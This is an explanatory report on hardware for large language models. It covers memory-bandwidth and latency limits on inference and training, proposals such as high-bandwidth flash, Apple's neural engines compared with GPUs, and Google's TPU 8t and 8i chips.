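Ma and Patterson (2026) make the fullest case for redesigning chips around memory in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. The two Google DeepMind colleagues call running language models "a crisis" because it costs companies so much. They argue that no GPU or TPU had yet been designed solely for this work. Makers had mostly scaled down their training chips, which suit prefill much better than decode.

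Most data-centre accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked chips of DRAM, the ordinary kind of computer memory. Each stack sits beside the processor and connects to it through a thousand or more wires.

| Generation | Year | Bandwidth per stack (GB/s) | Most dies per stack | Largest capacity per stack (GiB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | 2013 | 128 | 4 | 4 |
| HBM2 | 2016 | 307 | 8 | 8 |
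| HBM2E | 2019 | 461 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3 | 2022 | 819 | 12 | 24 |
| HBM3E | 2023 | 1,254 | 16 | 48 |
| HBM4 | 2026 | 2,048 | 16 | 64 |

The bandwidth of each memory stack has doubled about every three and a quarter years. The latest gain came from doubling the number of data connections to 2,048, although each connection is slightly slower than in HBM3E. Nvidia has also increased the number of stacks per GPU, from four on the V100 to eight on its newest GPUs. But the connections to memory sit along the edges of the processor, where space is limited.

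By Ma and Patterson's figures, the price of HBM rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth, because taller stacks and denser dies are harder to make. For ordinary DDR4 memory, the price per gigabyte fell 46% from 2022 to 2025, and the price per unit of bandwidth fell 55%. The HBM prices come from a 2024 Citi Research report, so the 2025 figures were presumably forecasts.

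DRAM dies are also improving more slowly. Manufacturers used to quadruple the capacity of a die every three to six years, but quadrupling the 8 gigabits of 2014 will take more than ten. Some companies tried to avoid DRAM by keeping the whole model in on-chip memory, but language models soon outgrew it.

Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 while bandwidth rose 17-fold, and they expect that gap to keep growing. This comparison is weaker than their others because language models don't use 64-bit arithmetic, and the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs has fallen since 2022. The 16-bit figures are better evidence that computing speed has grown faster than bandwidth.

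### Why the delay between chips matters

Latency, the delay before data starts to arrive, also slows decode. Large models have to be split across several chips, which exchange many small messages for every token. Training sends much larger messages, so engineers built the networks for bandwidth.

If eight chips share the 70-billion-parameter model, each reads only an eighth of the weights per token, which takes about 0.5 milliseconds. But the chips also have to combine their results about twice per layer, or 160 times per token. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, give about 10 microseconds as a typical delay for one exchange among eight Nvidia GPUs, based on measurements from 2018. The exchanges would add 1.6 milliseconds per token, so a single user would get about 470 tokens per second, less than twice as many as with one chip.

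More network bandwidth wouldn't fix this, because nearly all of the 10 microseconds is spent waiting. Each message for one user is only about 16 kilobytes, which the H100's links, at 900 GB/s, could carry in about 0.02 microseconds.

### Four proposals for decode

Ma and Patterson propose four directions for research. Their figures are rough comparisons of components, not measurements of complete systems.

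High-bandwidth flash (HBF) stacks flash dies the way HBM stacks DRAM, and would give each chip about ten times as much memory. Flash, the storage used in phones and solid-state drives, holds far more data per die than DRAM, and its capacity still doubles every three years.

| | One HBF stack | One HBM4 stack |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 512 GB | 48 GB |
| Read bandwidth | 1,638 GB/s | 1,638 GB/s |
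| Power | under 80 W | 40 W |
| Delay before data arrives | thousands of nanoseconds | 10–100 nanoseconds |
| Smallest read | 4,096 bytes | 32 bytes |
| Tolerance for rewriting | low | high |

Flash wears out with repeated writing, so HBF can't hold the KV cache, which changes with every token. HBF suits weights, which stay fixed once training ends, and reference material that changes slowly, such as a company's code or a collection of web pages. A system would still need some HBM.

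HBF adds capacity but not bandwidth. Reading a full stack takes about 0.31 seconds, so a dense model that filled one would produce only about three tokens per second for each user. A mixture-of-experts model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token could produce about 30 tokens per second for a single user. HBF therefore looks most useful for models that have very many parameters but use few of them at a time. Storing such a model in HBF would also take fewer chips, which would reduce the delays between them.

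Another approach is to put processors closer to the memory. Ma and Patterson distinguish two versions. Processing in memory puts small processors on the memory die and offers five to ten times the usual bandwidth per watt. Processing near memory keeps the processor on a separate die close by and offers two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. They prefer processing near memory for data centres, despite its lower bandwidth, because it is easier to program.

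With processing in memory, software has to divide the model into pieces of 32–64 MB that rarely need to communicate. The 35 GB of weights in the earlier example would have to be split into at least 500 such pieces. With processing near memory, where a piece can be 16–32 GB, two or three would be enough. Circuits made in a DRAM factory are also slower and use more power than those made in a logic factory, and they take up space that could hold data. These problems matter less on phones, which run smaller models for one user at a time.

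The third proposal, 3D stacking, is a form of processing near memory that puts the processor directly above or below the memory dies. Vertical wires through the silicon replace the connections along the edge. The simpler of two designs adds processors to the die at the bottom of an HBM stack. It has the same bandwidth as HBM but uses a half to a third of the power, because the data travels a shorter distance. A custom design could have many more vertical wires and therefore more bandwidth.

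The main drawback of stacking is heat, since a stack has less surface for cooling than dies laid side by side. Ma and Patterson suggest running the processor at a low clock speed and voltage, which would make it slower at arithmetic. That is a good tradeoff for decode, where most of the arithmetic capacity sits idle anyway, but it would be a poor one for prefill or training. Memory makers and chip designers may also have to agree on a standard connection.

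The last proposal is a network designed for short delays, even if that reduces bandwidth. Its chips would have more direct connections, so messages would pass through fewer intermediate points. Switches could add up results in transit, and chips could put small incoming messages straight into on-chip memory. Ma and Patterson also suggest that when a message is late, a chip could carry on with an earlier result or made-up data. That might be acceptable for some uses, but someone would have to show that the model's answers don't get worse.

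### What companies have done since

The low-latency network is the proposal closest to everyday use. In April 2026 Google announced that its TPU 8i chip would use a network called Boardfly. In Google's older design, 1,024 chips form an 8 × 8 × 16 grid whose opposite edges are joined. The farthest chip is halfway round in each dimension, so a message needs up to 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops. Boardfly needs at most seven. Gupta and Mugazambi, giving Google's own figures, say that this reduces delays by up to 50% in communication-heavy work, and that a separate circuit reduces the delay by a factor of five when combining results within a chip. ServeTheHome, covering Google's presentation at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, notes that mixture-of-experts models create new bottlenecks because they add so much network traffic.

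HBF is not yet on the market. The flash maker Sandisk and the memory maker SK Hynix published the first standard for it on 4 August 2026 (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix, Sandisk release first HBF specs*). The standard allows up to 512 GB per stack, with three grades of bandwidth from about 0.4 to 3 TB/s. Nine days later, Sandisk told investors that it had finished designing its first HBF die and sent it for manufacture. Sandisk plans samples for 2027 and mass production for 2028, according to TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026).

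Sandisk's schedule may have slipped. Its *Scaling the Memory Wall* gave the second half of 2026 as the target for delivering the first memory samples. StorageReview's *Sandisk Tapes Out Its First HBF Memory Die* describes a slide that gives 2027 for samples of inference products, though that may be a later stage.

Sandisk's simulations suggest that four GPUs with HBF could produce as many tokens as eight with HBM. This is weak evidence because Sandisk was simulating its own unfinished product, but the result is plausible for models that need many chips only because of their size. Google and Meta have joined the group developing HBF, but Nvidia has announced no plans to use it. Shilov (2026), in *New HBF spec outlines tech that can give GPUs terabytes*, also asks how much interest HBF will attract.

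The memory shortage of 2026 makes these problems more urgent, because unexpected demand pushed up the prices of every kind of memory and storage. In the earlier example, a TPU serving its maximum of 193 users uses 88% of its memory for their KV caches, so higher memory prices mostly raise the cost of long conversations. Ma and Patterson expect HBM and ordinary DRAM prices to keep diverging in the long run, but that is hard to test during a shortage.

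They also hope HBF will relieve the shortage by reducing the need for HBM, but it probably won't do so soon, because it would have to compete for production with ordinary flash that already sells at a high profit. TrendForce reports that Sandisk has already promised about half of its storage output for the 2027 financial year, and two thirds for 2028, to eight large customers. Sandisk expects gross margins of around 80% through 2030.

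### Communication in training

Training reuses weights far more than decode does, because each batch contains millions of tokens. An H100 doing 8-bit arithmetic reaches its balance point at about 600 FLOP per byte, which requires multiplying square matrices about 900 numbers on a side. Matrices in current training runs are much larger than that. Memory and the links between chips become a problem when the work is divided among more and more chips, because each chip then has smaller matrices and more results to exchange.

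There are four main ways to divide it, and each needs its own pattern of communication.

| Method | What each chip handles | What the chips exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Different tokens from the batch | Gradients, before each update of the weights |
| Pipeline parallelism | Different layers of the model | The output of one group of layers, which the next group needs |
| Tensor parallelism | Different parts of each matrix | Partial results, after every one or two multiplications |
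| Expert parallelism | Different sub-networks in a mixture of experts | Tokens on their way to the experts, and the results |

In data parallelism, N copies of a model each compute a gradient. The chips need at least N − 1 messages to add up the gradients and another N − 1 to send the total back. With many copies, each copy receives almost two numbers per parameter. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients, each copy receives about 280 GB at every update.

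Developers combine the methods to keep traffic down. The traffic from each method grows with the number of pieces it creates, but the number of chips is all those numbers multiplied together. For Falcon-180B, a 2023 model, developers used 64 copies, split the layers of each copy into eight groups, and split each matrix eight ways. This used 4,096 GPUs without any method creating more than 64 pieces.

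Communication between chips already slows training runs. *Life of a Token* (2026) cites several studies in which it takes up a significant share of training time and is sometimes the main bottleneck. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) reports that communication became the main problem for the Swiss project Apertus once training of its 70-billion-parameter model was stable. After much tuning, going from 32 GPUs to 4,096 made training roughly 100 times faster instead of 128 times, an efficiency of about 80%.

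### How large a training run can grow

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated how large a training run could get if it had to finish within three months. With mostly current technology, chips would start to lose efficiency at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI's summary, *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, puts the figure at 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which corresponds to a dense model with about 15 trillion parameters.

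Larger runs would still be possible, but wasteful. When bandwidth is the limit, ten times as many chips would make training only about five times faster, because each chip would do about half as much work. Faster arithmetic can even lower the limit for efficient training. In Epoch AI's model, the H100 has a lower limit than the older A100 because its memory and links improved less than its arithmetic.

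Latency eventually sets a firmer limit. Suppose a model has 120 layers and the chips need 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and exchange of results. Each layer needs two multiplications in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, so one update of the weights takes at least 4 × 120 × 9 microseconds, or 4.3 milliseconds. Three months allow at most about 1.8 billion updates. If each uses 4 million tokens, the model can train on at most about 7 × 10¹⁵ tokens.

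By a common rule, a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which here allows nearly 400 trillion parameters. The general formula is:

N ≤ t × B / (80 × L × d)

The largest possible training run is about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, based on the number of parameters, the training time, the number of tokens per batch, the number of layers and the delay. Adding chips could not raise this limit, because the updates have to happen one after another.

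Both limits depend on assumptions that could change. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that specialised links already on sale in 2024 would raise the first limit to about 10³⁰ FLOP. Larger batches would also help, because training would need fewer updates and each update would have more work to split among chips. But beyond a critical batch size, the extra tokens make each update only slightly better.

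The critical size seems to grow faster than the original estimate assumed. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that it depends mainly on the amount of training data and much less on the size of the model. Its formula is:

B = 17.75 × D^0.47

D is the number of training tokens. For a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, the formula allows batches of about 100 million tokens, compared with the 4 million used for Falcon-180B. Epoch AI calculates that if batches grow this quickly, efficiency would hold up to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, though this extrapolates the formula a long way. The evidence from small models is better supported. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill et al. (2025) increased the batch size during training and matched the results of a 1-billion-parameter model with 43% fewer updates.

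Communication can become a smaller share of the work as models grow. *Agora* (2026) describes a system for training over the internet in which each group of computers handles a fixed share of the layers. If a model becomes twice as wide and twice as deep, the arithmetic per token rises eightfold, but the data passing between groups only doubles. This doesn't contradict the other estimates, because *Agora* keeps the number of groups fixed, so a larger model takes longer to train. The limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe appear when developers add chips to finish on time.

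The first limit could matter within a year or so. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that training compute grows about fivefold a year. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so at that pace the largest runs would reach between 10²⁸ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP during 2027. Chips and networks will be better by then than the estimate assumed. Google's announcement of the TPU 8i also described a network that links 134,000 training chips. Even so, each chip's bandwidth to that network is only about 1% of its bandwidth to its own memory. Laboratories are therefore more likely to face a gradual loss of efficiency than a sudden stop.

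## Neural engines in phones and laptops

Every recent iPhone, iPad and Mac has a neural engine, a small accelerator built into the main chip. Many Windows laptops have a similar unit, usually called an NPU (neural processing unit). These units use very little energy for small, steady jobs such as recognising images. They are less useful for language models, because the GPU on the same chip usually generates text faster.

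### What a neural engine does

A phone's main chip combines a CPU, a GPU and a neural engine, which share one pool of memory. Apple publishes little about how its engine works. Bryngelson (2026), in *Apple Neural Engine*, reconstructed the design by measuring chips and decompiling Apple's software. The engine multiplies 16-bit floating-point numbers and adds the products at higher precision. Software compiles a whole network into a fixed program, which the engine runs without decoding instructions one at a time. The order of operations can't depend on intermediate results, so the engine can recognise images but can't run most ordinary software.

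Starting a job on Apple's neural engine takes a fixed amount of time. On an M1 chip, a tiny network took about 190 microseconds per run, and about 98% of that was overhead. The engine therefore works best when it gets a complete network at once. Apps reach it through Apple's Core ML software, which divides each network among the CPU, GPU and neural engine and doesn't report which one ran each part.

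The main advantage of neural engines is energy efficiency. A phone has a small battery and no fan, so anything that runs for long has to draw little power. Cooling is a problem even in a tablet. In *Apple Announces M4 SoC*, Smith (2024) expected heat to limit the iPad Pro's GPU under any sustained load.

*A predictive, per-engine energy roofline of the Apple Neural Engine* (Bryngelson, 2026) compares the engine with the GPU on one laptop chip, the M5 Pro. The GPU ranges cover two software libraries.

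| Network | Engine, time per run | GPU, time per run | Engine, energy per run | GPU, energy per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (recognises images) | 0.33 ms | 1.6–2.0 ms | 2.3 mJ | 21–33 mJ |
| MiniLM (encodes sentences) | 0.53 ms | 0.65–1.9 ms | 2.7 mJ | 12–18 mJ |
| ViT-B/16 (a larger image model) | 18.3 ms | 3.0–15.9 ms | 66 mJ | 100–578 mJ |

A camera app that ran ResNet-18 on 30 frames a second would use about 0.07 watts on the neural engine and 0.6 to 1 watt on the GPU. These figures exclude memory power and the chip's idle power. The laptop was plugged in and had a fan, so a phone's numbers would differ.

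The independent blogger maderix measured the neural engine in Apple's M4 chip at 2.8 watts under full load and zero when idle, in *Inside the M4 Apple Neural Engine, Part 2*. At its peak, the engine did 6.6 trillion 16-bit operations per joule. That is about five times the rated efficiency of Nvidia's H100 for 16-bit matrix arithmetic, though the H100's power also has to cover its memory. The post's figures imply a gap of about 50 times because they list the H100 at only 0.13 trillion operations per joule, about a tenth of its rated efficiency.

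### From the A11 to the M6

Apple's first neural engine came in the A11 chip of 2017. It had two cores and did up to 600 billion operations per second, according to Apple (2017). WikiChip lists the A11 as the second phone chip with such a unit, after HiSilicon's Kirin 970.

The table shows how the ratings have grown. The M4's figure comes from Apple's announcement of the chip, those for the M2 and M3 from Smith, and those for the A16 and A17 Pro from PhoneArena's *Apple's A18 and A18 Pro APs will feature a more powerful Neural*.

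| Chip | Year | Trillion operations per second | Number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| A11 | 2017 | 0.6 | unclear |
| A16 | 2022 | 17 | unclear |
| M2 | 2022 | 15.8 | 16-bit |
| M3 | 2023 | 18 | 16-bit |
| A17 Pro | 2023 | 35 | 8-bit |
| M4 | 2024 | 38 | probably 8-bit |

The rating rose 63-fold from the A11 to the M4, but a factor of two probably came from the change of number format. Apple didn't specify the format for the M4, but Smith thought 8-bit most likely because Apple had used it for the A17 Pro. If so, the M4's gain over the M3 was only about 5% when both are rated in the same format, as Tom's Hardware's *Alleged Apple M4 Geekbench scores show incremental improvement in machine learning* points out.

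The M4 neural engine's rating of 38 trillion operations per second overstates what most programs will get. In maderix's tests, the engine peaked at 19 trillion at 16 bits and was no faster at 8 bits, because it expands 8-bit weights to 16 bits before multiplying. Software that also keeps the intermediate results in 8 bits might gain some speed.

At 16 bits, the engine's speed rose about 20% between the M2 and the M4. Apple said the M5's engine had improved but gave no percentage, as 9to5Mac noted. Bryngelson measured a peak of about 23 trillion operations per second on the M5 Pro, using a stack of 16 convolution layers like those in image-recognition networks. That is about a fifth more than maderix's peak for the M4. Growth has slowed a great deal since the M2. The engine's rating rose about 26-fold from the A11 to the M2, but the M5 Pro's measured speed is only about 1.5 times the M2's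 rating.

The M6, which Apple (2026) announced in August, has up to twice the peak neural engine performance of earlier generations because it contains two 16-core engines. It is also Apple's first 2 nm chip, and the denser process helped make room for the extra circuits.

### Qualcomm's NPU and the Copilot+ minimum

Microsoft made NPU ratings a selling point for Windows laptops in 2024. Its Copilot+ PC label, for machines that run certain AI features locally, requires an NPU rated at 40 trillion operations per second or more. Qualcomm's laptop NPU, rated at 45 trillion, meets the minimum, while Apple's M4 would narrowly miss it.

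Yet Creative Strategies' *More Core, More Power* reports that the M4 Max, a larger version of the M4, scored 3.2 times as high as a Qualcomm laptop on the Geekbench AI test with 16-bit numbers and 2.2 times as high with shorter ones. The scores also depend on software and the rest of the chip, so they don't prove that Apple's engine is better, but they suggest that the rating is a poor guide to real performance.

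A neural engine's rating in operations per second is a poor guide to how fast a laptop can generate text. A model with 3 billion parameters that writes 20 tokens per second, using 2 operations per parameter for each token, needs 2 × 3 × 10⁹ × 20, or 0.12 trillion, operations per second. That is 0.3% of the 40 trillion Microsoft requires for Copilot+ PCs.

Memory is a tighter limit than neural engine speed. Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, runs on the iPhone 15 Pro but not on the ordinary iPhone 15. The Pro's neural engine is rated twice as fast, but PhoneArena attributes the difference in support to memory, which is 8 GB in the Pro and 6 GB in the ordinary model.

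### Language models on the engine, GPU and CPU

Bryngelson also ran a small transformer on all three processors of the M5 Pro. It had eight layers and about 600 million weights, which take up 1.2 GB at 16 bits each. The weights were random, so the output was meaningless, but the processors did the same amount of work as they would for a trained model.

| | Neural engine | GPU | CPU |
|---|---|---|---|
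| Number format | 16-bit | 16-bit | 32-bit |
| Tokens per second, one user | 115 | 200 | 11 |
| Energy per token | 28 mJ | about 52 mJ | not reported |
| Peak speed on matrix multiplication, trillion FLOP/s | 10.2 | 30.9 | 1.9 |

Memory bandwidth limits the engine's speed. Each token takes 1.22 billion FLOP, which the engine could do in 0.12 milliseconds at its peak. But it also has to read 1.2 GB of weights for each token, and the fastest it read weights in a separate test was about 143 GB/s. At that rate, reading them takes 8.4 milliseconds, 70 times as long as the arithmetic. This allows at most 119 tokens per second, close to the measured speed of 115.

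The GPU is faster because it can read the same memory at about 240 GB/s. The neural engine uses about half the energy per token, so it could still be the better choice for background work on battery power.

The CPU result is only a rough reference, since 32-bit weights take up twice as much memory as 16-bit weights. CPUs can outperform neural engines on small models. On an M4 Max, *Orion* (2026) ran GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019, at 283 tokens per second on the CPU and 170 on the neural engine. Each job sent to the engine added about 2.3 milliseconds of overhead, which is large compared with the 3.5 milliseconds the CPU took to generate a whole token.

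On the M5 Pro, 8-bit weights made the engine only 7% faster, although shorter weights should help when bandwidth is the limit. The circuits that unpack the weights had become the bottleneck. Energy per token still fell by 20%. On the ordinary M4, which has slower memory, 8-bit weights made the engine 1.3 to 2 times as fast. With a different 4-bit encoding, the M5 Pro's engine reached 203 tokens per second, about as fast as the GPU at 16 bits. Bryngelson didn't test the GPU at 4 bits, which would probably have made it faster too. The same encoding lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points.

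Software can also produce more tokens from each reading of the weights. In speculative decoding, a method that needs little compute guesses several tokens ahead, and the model checks them all in one pass. In the guide to the engine, Bryngelson reports that this raised the speed of TinyLlama, a small model, from 35 tokens per second to between 42 and 56 on factual prose, and to as many as 128 on repetitive text. The output did not change.

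That guide concludes that the engine suits encoders, which read a whole input at once, but not models that write one token at a time. With 16 streams of text at once, it found the GPU 4.6 times as energy-efficient as the engine, while the later study found the engine 1.6 times as efficient as the GPU. Software probably explains most of the difference. The earlier program sent the engine 40 to 50 separate jobs per token and moved some steps to other processors because 16-bit rounding errors could change which token the model chose. The later program compiled the whole model into a single job. Even with the later program, the GPU was more efficient at 32 streams.

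These units are better suited to prefill than to decode. Bryngelson cites a study of a Qualcomm phone chip in which the NPU was better than the GPU at prefill but worse at decode.

### Matrix units inside the GPU

Apple changed its GPU architecture with the M5 in 2025, adding a matrix-multiplication unit to each core. The unit, which Apple calls a Neural Accelerator, is much like Nvidia's tensor cores. Apple (2025) advertised up to 3.5 times the AI performance of the previous generation. According to 9to5Mac, the GPU's peak speed for AI work rose up to fourfold, while memory bandwidth rose by nearly 30%, to 153 GB/s. Prefill, which is limited mainly by computing speed, could therefore become several times faster, but decode, which is limited mainly by memory bandwidth, could gain only about 30% with the same model and number format.

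The M6 continues in this direction. Its GPU has nearly 30% more peak speed for AI than the M5's, but only about 10% more memory bandwidth. Apple says the higher peak speed makes prompt processing faster.

Bryngelson's measurements on four chips suggest how the new units affected efficiency. The middle columns of the table give billions of FLOP per joule on one large matrix multiplication, and the last column gives the engine's advantage on the 16-layer convolution stack.

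| Chip | Engine | GPU | Engine's advantage | Engine's advantage on convolutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 Max | 775 | 192 | 4.0× | 14.5× |
| M2 Pro | 773 | 214 | 3.6× | 12.9× |
| M4 | 1,020 | 209 | 4.9× | 13.9× |
| M5 Pro | 751 | 499 | 1.5× | 13.1× |

The GPU's efficiency at multiplying matrices more than doubled in the generation that added matrix units, and the neural engine lost most of its advantage. The matrix units are the most likely cause, although the study didn't isolate their effect. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so there is now less reason to run them on a separate engine. The GPU is also easier to program and reads memory faster.

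The neural engine kept its large advantage on the convolution stack, although the GPU was about 5% more efficient on a single very large convolution. A separate engine therefore still makes sense for cameras and other steady small tasks. Apple doubled the neural engine in the M6, so the company doesn't seem to be phasing it out.

### Why frontier models stay in data centres

Specialised chip architectures have reached the mass market. Apple alone has more than 2.5 billion devices in use, and nearly every active iPhone and iPad has a neural engine. But these units have little to do with progress in the most capable language models, which developers train and mostly run in data centres.

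The largest models don't fit on ordinary consumer devices. The M6 supports up to 32 GB of memory, while Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra would need about 310 GB at 4.5 bits per weight.

Training a large language model on these engines is even less feasible. At the 19 trillion operations per second that maderix measured, one M4 engine would need more than 800,000 years to do the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. A million of them would take about ten months, even with no delays from moving data or coordinating the engines. Apple's engine also has no built-in operations for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Bryngelson built that step from other operations and trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits with about 91% accuracy.

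Local devices can save energy when they serve one person. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) estimates that Nvidia's L4, a data-centre GPU, uses 2.4 times as much energy per token as Apple's M2 Pro when both run an 11-billion-parameter model. The estimate is based on rated power rather than measured power, and the advantage largely disappears when a server handles many requests at once.

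Apple sells a desktop chip for much larger models, the M5 Ultra. Its memory bandwidth is 1.2 TB/s, about a seventh that of Google's TPU 8i. Apple promotes the chip's ability to run "massive AI models", but credits the GPU and its matrix units, along with the faster memory, rather than the neural engine.

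## Whether the industry is moving to narrower chips

Data-centre chips range from processors that run any program to a chip that runs a single language model. The industry has already made one large move to narrower chips, from CPUs to GPUs. A second move, from GPUs to chips such as Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium, is under way, but Nvidia's GPUs still accounted for about 80% of tracked spending at the end of 2025. Chips that are narrower still can generate text several times faster than a GPU, but they either have little memory or can't switch models.

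### From general to narrow

| Type of chip | What it runs | Main gain over the type above | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU | Any program | – | – |
| GPU with matrix units | Highly parallel arithmetic | Far more arithmetic and memory bandwidth | Slow at step-by-step work, harder to program |
| TPU or Trainium | Mostly neural networks | Slightly less overhead, and no Nvidia profit margin for the company that designs it | Less ready-made software |
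| Chip built around on-chip memory (Groq, Cerebras) | Mostly finished models | Much faster text for each user | Very little memory per unit of silicon |
| Chip with one model wired in (Taalas) | One model | No need to fetch weights at all | The model can't be replaced |

The step from CPU to GPU changes the chip most. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel server CPU with Nvidia's P100 GPU. The CPU does 28 calculations in parallel and the GPU does 3,584. The GPU runs at about a third of the clock speed, so it can do roughly 45 times as much arithmetic. It also has almost ten times the memory bandwidth. But it takes 80 clock cycles to reach its nearest cache, compared with 5 to 12 for the CPU, which makes it worse at work whose next step is hard to predict. The speedups Nvidia reports range from 5 times for a plasma-physics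 program to more than 35 times for an image-recognition network.

Moving from GPUs to narrower chips is now a smaller step because GPUs have become narrower too, and their matrix units have removed most of the instruction overhead. TPUs and Trainium chips are also less narrow than people often assume, since both can train models as well as run them (Dilmegani, *Top 30+ AI Chip Makers*).

Their main drawback is software. Google's tools for the TPU centre on a programming framework called JAX, while many outside developers use PyTorch. Outsiders running open models on TPUs therefore relied on a layer that translated between them, which caused many problems. Google has built a replacement, TorchTPU, that runs PyTorch directly. Tuning the first large model for it still took hundreds of hours of engineering, according to Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam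 Ahead*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### Google's split between training and inference

Until 2026, Google's main TPUs handled both training and inference. In April 2026, Google announced an eighth generation with separate chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Its chief technologist, Amin Vahdat, described them as "two distinct, purpose-built architectures" in *Our eighth generation TPUs*.

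| | TPU 8t | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in FP4, trillion FLOP/s | 12,600 | 10,100 |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 6,528 GB/s | 8,601 GB/s |
| On-chip memory | 128 MB | 384 MB |
| Special circuits | SparseCore | Collectives Acceleration Engine |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly |

The 8i can do 20% less arithmetic per second than the 8t but has 32% more memory bandwidth. Its balance point is about 1,170 FLOP per byte, compared with about 1,930 for the 8t, which makes it better suited to decode. The change is modest, though. For a single user and a model that fits on one chip, the 8i could generate text at most 1.3 times as fast as the 8t.

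The 8i also has 384 MB of on-chip memory, three times as much as the previous TPU generation. According to Gupta and Mugazambi, this lets it hold more of the KV cache on the chip, so the cores wait less. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier memory example, each token adds about 164 kilobytes to the cache, so 384 MB would hold about 2,300 tokens. That is enough for one user's short conversation, but long conversations or many users at once still need HBM.

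The special circuits differ because the two jobs use memory and networks differently. The 8t keeps SparseCore, which looks up scattered entries in large tables. On the 8i, Google replaced the previous generation's four SparseCores with one Collectives Acceleration Engine. This engine adds up partial results from different cores, a step that decoding requires for every token.

The largest difference is in the network. The older 3D torus needs up to 16 hops to connect 1,024 chips. Boardfly puts four chips on a board, eight boards in a group and up to 36 groups in a system. Each board has a direct link to every other board in its group, and each group to every other group. If the four chips on a board are all one hop apart, the longest route is:

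- one hop across the first board, to the chip with the right outgoing link
- one hop to another board in the group
- one hop across that board
- one hop to the destination group
- three more hops to get from the arrival point to the right chip, again across a board, to another board and across it

The total is seven, 56% fewer than in the torus. The torus remains a good design for training, where chips mostly exchange large amounts of data with their neighbours. Vahdat told ITPro that Google's usual way of connecting chips "didn't support latency, it supported throughput" (*Google Cloud announces eighth-generation TPUs, boasting AI training and inference leaps*, 2026).

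*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) describes two more systems that Google added in November 2026. The 8i Max puts two 8i chips in one package for work with very long inputs. The 8tx is for customers such as governments and regulated companies that need to keep their data isolated while running models.

Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* reports that the 8tx uses the same silicon as the 8t, with the Boardfly network and an AMD host processor. Google is therefore selling its training chip for inference. This suggests that its training and inference designs are still similar, and that much of the specialisation is in the network and the host computer, which are cheaper to change than a chip. Reusing the silicon also explains how Google could offer new systems "in a matter of months rather than years".

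Doubling the 8i's specifications gives the 8i Max about 20,200 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 and 17,200 GB/s of memory bandwidth. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's Rubin GPU at 50,000 trillion FLOP/s and 22,000 GB/s. Google's most specialised inference package therefore has about 40% of the arithmetic throughput and 78% of the bandwidth of a GPU that can also train models. It may still be cheaper per token, but Google has not published its price.

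### What outsiders have measured

Google says the 8t gives up to 2.7 times as much training performance per dollar as Ironwood, the previous generation, and the 8i gives up to 80% more inference performance per dollar. It also says both do up to twice as much work per watt. Outsiders have had little chance to check these figures. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page still listed all four eighth-generation systems as "coming soon" in mid-November 2026.

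In September 2026 an outside team, Ibarra and colleagues, measured Ironwood against Nvidia's B200 and B300. They used an open model with 397 billion parameters, 8-bit numbers, inputs of about 8,000 tokens and outputs of about 1,000.

| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens at 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens with a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
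| Tokens per second per chip at 20 tokens per second for each user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that load | 5.4 s | 3.8 s | 2.4 s |

At the load in the last two rows, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, but only about 5% more tokens per chip. The rest of the advantage came from its lower cost per hour, which by these figures was about 30% below the B200's and 46% below the B300's. The Nvidia chips were faster in most of the tests.

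The comparison also left out some of Nvidia's strengths. Ironwood has no FP4 circuits, and Nvidia's GPUs still lead when they use FP4, which sacrifices some quality. Nvidia was about 30% ahead on cost at medium response times when it connected 72 GPUs and ran prefill and decode on separate ones. Google does this internally, but its software for outside customers wasn't ready. Google's engineers helped tune the TPU software, and the hourly costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates. The results are still the best available evidence that a TPU can compete on cost outside Google, and they show that price matters more than speed.

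### Chips that keep the model on the chip

HBM limits how fast a GPU or TPU can generate text, so some companies have left it out. Groq's first chip, made on a 14 nm process, has 230 MB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 80 terabytes per second, more than nine times that of the TPU 8i's HBM. The compiler schedules every operation in advance, so the chip doesn't need caches or other hardware to deal with unpredictable delays.

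Each of these chips has little memory. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters takes up 70 GB, so it needs at least 305 of them. Groq used 576 to run Meta's Llama 2 model of that size. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI services, measured this system at 241 tokens per second in early 2024, several times faster than most GPU services at the time.

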